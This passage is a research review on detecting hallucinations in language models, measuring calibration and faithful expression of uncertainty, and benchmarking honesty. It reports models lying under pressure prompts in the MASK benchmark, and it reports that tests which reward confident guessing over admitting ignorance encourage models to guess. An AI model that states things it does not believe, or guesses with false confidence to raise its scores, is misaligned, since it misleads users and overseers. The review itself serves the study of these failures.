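True sentences can also get bad scores. Suppose a biography correctly mentions a minor award that only three of the 20 samples mention. The other 17 neither support nor contradict the sentence, so a judge that follows its instructions will answer "No" 17 times, giving a score of 0.85. The contradiction classifier may not avoid this problem. An omission should count as neutral, but the formula discards the neutral category and compares only entailment and contradiction.

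Agreement between samples is evidence of how settled a model's answer is, and only indirectly of whether the answer is true. It still matters for honesty, because a model that states five different birthplaces as fact in five attempts is overstating its confidence, while one that gives the same wrong birthplace every time may be making an honest mistake.

### Probes, and the word "lying"

A model's internal states might reveal errors that it repeats in every sample. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Findings of EMNLP 2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is paired with a false version that gives the number as 34. The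 probe's input was the 4,096 numbers that one of the model's layers computed at the statement's last token. They always tested the probe on a topic that was absent from its training, so it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic.

The probe, using the best of five layers, was right 71% of the time for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 54% both for the same kind of classifier trained on BERT's representation of the sentences and for prompting OPT itself with a few worked examples.

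The probe did worse on text that the model had written. For 245 sentences generated by OPT, its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It tended to label plausible sentences as true, and it labelled about 70% of all the sentences true when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, which raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%. GPT-4 reached 84% when they asked it which sentences were true. The probe's lower figures on generated text matter more than the 71% and 83%, because a hallucination detector has to work on what models write.

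The title's reference to lying goes beyond what the experiment tested, because a model that reads "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" has not asserted anything. The labels also came from reference tables, so the probe learned to predict whether statements are true, not whether the model believes them. Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge in their limitations section that detecting whether the model is sure may be more useful.

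One explanation for how a model could write something false and then represent it as false is that it cannot take back a token once it has written it. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it is hard to finish truthfully. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. This looks more like a result of the opening words than a lie.

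*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined cases in which a probe and the model's own answer disagree, which earlier work had compared to deception. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the answer was uncertain. Sometimes each was more accurate on different questions, and combining them could improve accuracy. These results look more like two imperfect measurements of the same thing than like a model that knows the truth and hides it.

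Probes also take little compute to run, because they need no extra samples. Researchers at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, used them to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They labelled the training data with the help of web searches, so the method needs outside sources during training but not afterwards. They compared their probes with semantic entropy, a method related to SelfCheckGPT that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the probe had an AUC of 0.90 and semantic entropy 0.71. AUC is usually the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated item a higher score than a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance.

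Probes can fail on unfamiliar material. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that much of a leading detector's score on one popular dataset came from a spurious correlation. Once they controlled for this, the detector did no better than simple probes, and every method they analysed was close to random on data unlike its training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reran Azaria and Mitchell's probe on altered versions of statements and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. A probe may therefore have learned what true sentences in its training set look like, which would explain good results on template sentences and poor ones elsewhere.

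### How researchers graded the detectors

To evaluate a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE to decide this, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer. One common version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, and labels an answer as hallucinated if the overlap score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shares only one of its six words and scores 0.29, so it is labeled a hallucination. If the reference is "University of Oxford", the wrong answer "University of Cambridge" scores 0.67 and is counted as correct.

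*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) compared ROUGE with human judgments on 200 answers. ROUGE caught 95.7% of the wrong answers (its recall), but only 40.1% of the answers it marked as wrong were actually wrong (its precision). GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers is probably higher.

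They then graded six detectors again, using GPT-4o-mini's verdicts instead of ROUGE's. The abstract reports drops of up to 45.9%. The 45.9% drop is for perplexity, a detector that measures how improbable the model found its own answer. Its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on one set of questions. The difference is 45.9% of the lower score, or 31.5% of the original one. Even so, 0.584 is not far above chance, so the detector lost most of its apparent skill.

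Other results changed much less. Semantic entropy's average fell from 0.782 under ROUGE to 0.712 under the new judge for Mistral, and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. SelfCheckGPT was not among the detectors tested, and its original evaluation used human labels, so this criticism does not apply to it directly.

Much of the inflation in detectors' measured performance seems to come from answer length. ROUGE gives long answers low scores even when they are right, and some detectors give long answers high suspicion scores, so the two agree on long answers whether or not those answers contain errors. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which adds no information, one score rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

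Answer length is also somewhat informative, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues used the average length of several sampled answers as a detector, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answers were wrong. For Mistral it scored 0.713, ahead of perplexity at 0.635 and just behind semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama it scored 0.721, behind both. Unless a new detector clearly beats answer length, its results don't show that it detects anything about facts.

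The revised grading in *The Illusion of Progress* is also flawed because it counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, so a detector earns credit for flagging a response in which the model says it doesn't know. That may be reasonable for measuring how often a model is useful, but it penalizes honest behaviour.

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (Findings of EMNLP 2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on four datasets and 37 language models in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, and concluded that the field needs more robust metrics. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues listed properties that a good test of hallucination detectors should have, and found no existing test with all of them.

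### Confident errors and admitted doubt

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only a confident error should count as a hallucination. Of the 91 papers they surveyed with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined the term roughly this way. They also asked 24 first authors of such papers whether hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty. All but one agreed, though only four said their own work had done so.

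Kim and colleagues sorted wrong answers by asking each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and different amounts of randomness. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion", meaning it was recoverable. If every attempt was wrong and none expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation", meaning it was persistent. If every attempt failed but at least one expressed doubt, they classified the question as expressed uncertainty. They sorted the answers twice, the second time adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

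The table shows how the errors divided, and what share of each type went undetected by seven detectors that rely on some sign of uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT:

| Type of error | Share of errors | Missed | Share with "I don't know" allowed | Missed with "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Admitted doubt | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

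When "I don't know" was an allowed answer, the detectors missed half of the persistent errors. They also gave their highest average suspicion score, 0.57, to questions where the model admitted doubt, compared with 0.42 for each of the other types. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because their definition of hallucination excludes admitted doubt.

That conclusion is too harsh, because the labels apply to questions, not to individual answers. The detectors saw only the answer to the original question. A model could answer that question confidently and wrongly, then admit doubt when a later prompt invited it to, which would put the question in the "admitted doubt" row. A user would still want the original answer flagged, because it overstated the model's confidence.

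The 50.4% also applies to few errors. Out of 100 wrong answers given when "I don't know" was allowed, about four are persistent, and the detectors miss two of them. They miss about 23 of the 64 recoverable errors. Recoverable errors are not easy to spot by resampling, because for a typical recoverable question only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer with one model and 13% with the other. If the wrong answers agree with each other, comparing them will not reveal the error.

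The study used short trivia questions and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The detectors' results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points around the 50.4% average. Detectors that read internal states were better at finding persistent errors than those that relied on expressed doubt, as expected, since a persistent error by definition comes with no expression of doubt.

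A method that detects an error may still fail to correct it. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods. Those that relied on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 2–4% of the persistent ones. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

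## Calibration, expressed doubt and honesty

Even a model that cannot correct an error can tell the reader how sure it is. This helps only if its confidence matches how often it is right, which is what calibration means. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

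ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 (70%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence scores don't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The model above got 66 of its 100 answers right. If it had put "66% sure" after every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't show which 34 answers were wrong. We also need to measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

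### Asking a model how sure it is

A model's token probabilities are often well calibrated after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Further training on human feedback tends to make them less calibrated, because it concentrates probability on the answers people prefer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., EMNLP 2023) tested whether models trained this way give better calibrated confidence figures when a prompt asks for them.

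They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Many providers did not reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by drawing ten samples and counting how often the commonest answer came up. For stated confidence, one of their prompts asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and they kept the guess with the highest. The table gives the calibration error of the sampled estimate, followed by that of the stated one:

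| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

(They describe averaging squared gaps, which would turn the 0.12 in the example above into 0.024.)

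Stated confidence was better calibrated in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for several guesses made a large difference, as ChatGPT's error on SciQ fell only to 0.234 with a single guess. People also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first.

Stated confidence was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this takes the accuracy of a model's most confident answers and averages it over every possible cut-off. On SciQ, ChatGPT scored 0.752 on this measure with sampled confidence and 0.763 with stated confidence and four guesses. Most of the gain in calibration there seems to have come from lowering the confidence numbers to a realistic level. These models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

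### Wording that matches the model's own doubt

Calibration compares a model's confidence with the facts. Honesty also requires the model's wording to match its own uncertainty, whatever the facts are. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (EMNLP 2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a measure of this faithful uncertainty:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the statements in an answer

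Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a statement being true, judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further sampled answers that do not contradict it. Suppose a model says without hedging that someone was born in Lyon, so its decisiveness is 1, but 12 of the 20 samples name other cities. Its confidence is 0.4, so its faithfulness is also 0.4. If the model had hedged enough to lower decisiveness to 0.4, it would have scored 1. An unhedged answer that all 20 samples repeated would also score 1, even if it was wrong.

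Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of questions. To compare models fairly, they averaged the scores evenly over ten bands of confidence, so a model that always answers decisively scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express doubt raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70, the highest result, but most scores stayed below 0.6.

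The scale has a flaw, though. A model that hedged every answer to the same middling degree would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than every model in the study. Its hedging would be as useless to a reader as "66% sure" after every answer. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is stronger evidence than the scores. It was only weak even in two of the best cases, so the models often hedged when their confidence was high and answered decisively when it was low.

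*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, measuring confidence much as SelfCheckGPT does. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 by default, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five simple prompts for each dataset. The paper also proposes prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence and express its doubt in the answer. These improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a plain request for hedging 83% of the time.

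Liu and colleagues also tried three methods meant to align confidence with accuracy. Without them, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence figures with one fitted number, often helped and did little harm, with scores from 0.47 to 0.69. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model state facts and reflect on them before answering, cut scores to 0.17–0.29. SAR, which estimates uncertainty mainly from the tokens that matter most to the meaning, cut them to 0.10–0.17.

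Liu and colleagues conclude that calibrating for accuracy can damage faithfulness. That may be right, but some of the drop may come from how faithfulness is scored. If a model's answers cover the whole range of confidence, even the most misleading wording possible should score about 0.25. The lowest scores are 0.10, which suggests that the answers covered only part of the range.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked in models' internal states for the source of the mismatch. They collected the questions that a model answered with the most and the least expressed doubt, and averaged its internal states for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of internal states. Adding it to the states while the model writes makes the answers more doubtful, and subtracting it makes them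 more assertive. A direction found on one set of questions also worked on two others.

Expressed doubt correlated only moderately with semantic entropy, a measure of the model's actual uncertainty. The average correlation was about 0.3 in three models of seven or eight billion parameters and 0.60 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The weak correlation is partly an artefact of how semantic entropy handles refusals. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its samples agree, so its semantic entropy is low, as if it were certain. This probably explains why the smaller Llama had a correlation of just 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43% of the questions.

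Ji and colleagues then added the direction wherever a model expressed less doubt than its entropy warranted. For the smaller Llama, averaged over three datasets, the answers changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by nearly a third, but mostly because the model refused more often. Only a small share of answers became the hedged statements the method was meant to encourage.

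### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of hallucination on how researchers grade models. Their argument begins with pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model straight out of pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

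Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that more hallucination tests will help while the main tests reward guessing.

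They propose changing the scoring of the main tests and stating the rule in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, then:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake.) A guess with a 25% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2, so the model should say "I don't know". With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

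The argument shows that tests reward guessing, but not how much of models' guessing results from those tests. Another objection, raised in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), is that such a rule provides an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its chance of being right. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But abstaining when uncertain would not prevent errors that a model makes confidently, such as the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues studied.

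### Testing the remedy

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters, using an equivalent scoring rule. At a threshold of t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstains. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less.

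Models misjudge their chances of being right, but they also seem to decide badly when told those chances. Moon gave models the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Some models partly relied on their own estimates instead of the supplied probability, which weakens the test, but the result suggests that self-knowledge alone would not be enough for models to decide well when to answer.

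A model that abstains often is not necessarily honest, either. At t = 0.5, the models with the extra line answered only 7% of the questions. Moon also had a separate program apply the threshold to the models' own estimates of whether they were right, after correcting those estimates against known answers. The program accepted 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right, so the models had declined many questions on which they had a better than even chance of being right. But when Moon fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to another, the program sometimes did worse than abstaining every time.

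Larger models respond somewhat better. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models for the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). These models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Training models to follow confidence thresholds has had mixed results. One of Moon's models, trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, but at 0.75 it still did no better than abstaining every time. A different model beat that baseline at 0.75 after training on only two thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026)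 reviews earlier failures to train one model for every threshold, which the researchers involved attributed to noisy training and limited model capacity.

### From factuality to honesty

Research on factuality can reduce a model's false statements without making the model more honest, because even a model with perfect knowledge could lie. Models that know more generally make fewer false statements, although the strongest models still fail to recall many facts they have encoded, and some questions have no answer that a model could know.

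Developers have sometimes conflated honesty with factual accuracy. In 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models are "providing accurate and factual information". An honest mistake would fail such a test, but a lie that happened to be true would pass.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, who criticize that definition, tried to measure honesty separately. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

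1. A neutral prompt asks the model about the claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, two further questions check whether related answers fit. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
2. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
3. A language model works out what each response asserts, and a program compares the statement with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie. Evasive answers and cases with no consistent belief do not.

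The test measures accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest rate among the ten leading models listed. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples, because many responses were evasive. These models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). However, Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the share of lies, so a model with no consistent belief cannot lose points. Smaller models fail the consistency checks more often, which may make them look more honest. The results are good evidence that scale alone does not make models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

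A deeper objection is that the elicited answers may not be beliefs. A model might give one stable answer to neutral questions and another when asked to write as a company spokesman, without holding either to be true. Ren and colleagues respond that they left out obvious role-play, and that larger models' answers are more consistent. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. But those replies are also answers to a neutral question, so they cannot show whether such answers express beliefs.

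The objection is weaker for one of the six types of prompt in MASK. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes this type as privately giving the model the relevant facts and encouraging it to tell the user something else. Because the prompt supplies the facts, there is no need to elicit the model's belief. The resulting statement would mislead the user, whatever we call it.

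MASK is more reliable for comparing models than for judging single responses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that MASK's labels often disagreed with those of a language model that read the whole exchange. MASK checks only one claim per example, so it misses lies about anything else. The paper accepts that MASK will probably still show differences between models.

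Later work suggests that a model can become more honest without gaining new knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B raised its share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model knew the facts or the prompt supplied them, and smaller for invented statistics.

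Among more recent models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high for honesty when *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on 12 models that can also process images. The study also had the models play a game in which an impostor tries to deceive the other players. The two GPT-5 models still won about as often as average in that role. Deceiving an opponent in a game is hardly dishonest in the ordinary sense, and a model that is good at it can still resist pressure to lie in a press statement. The study does not treat MASK as a reliable predictor of success in the game.
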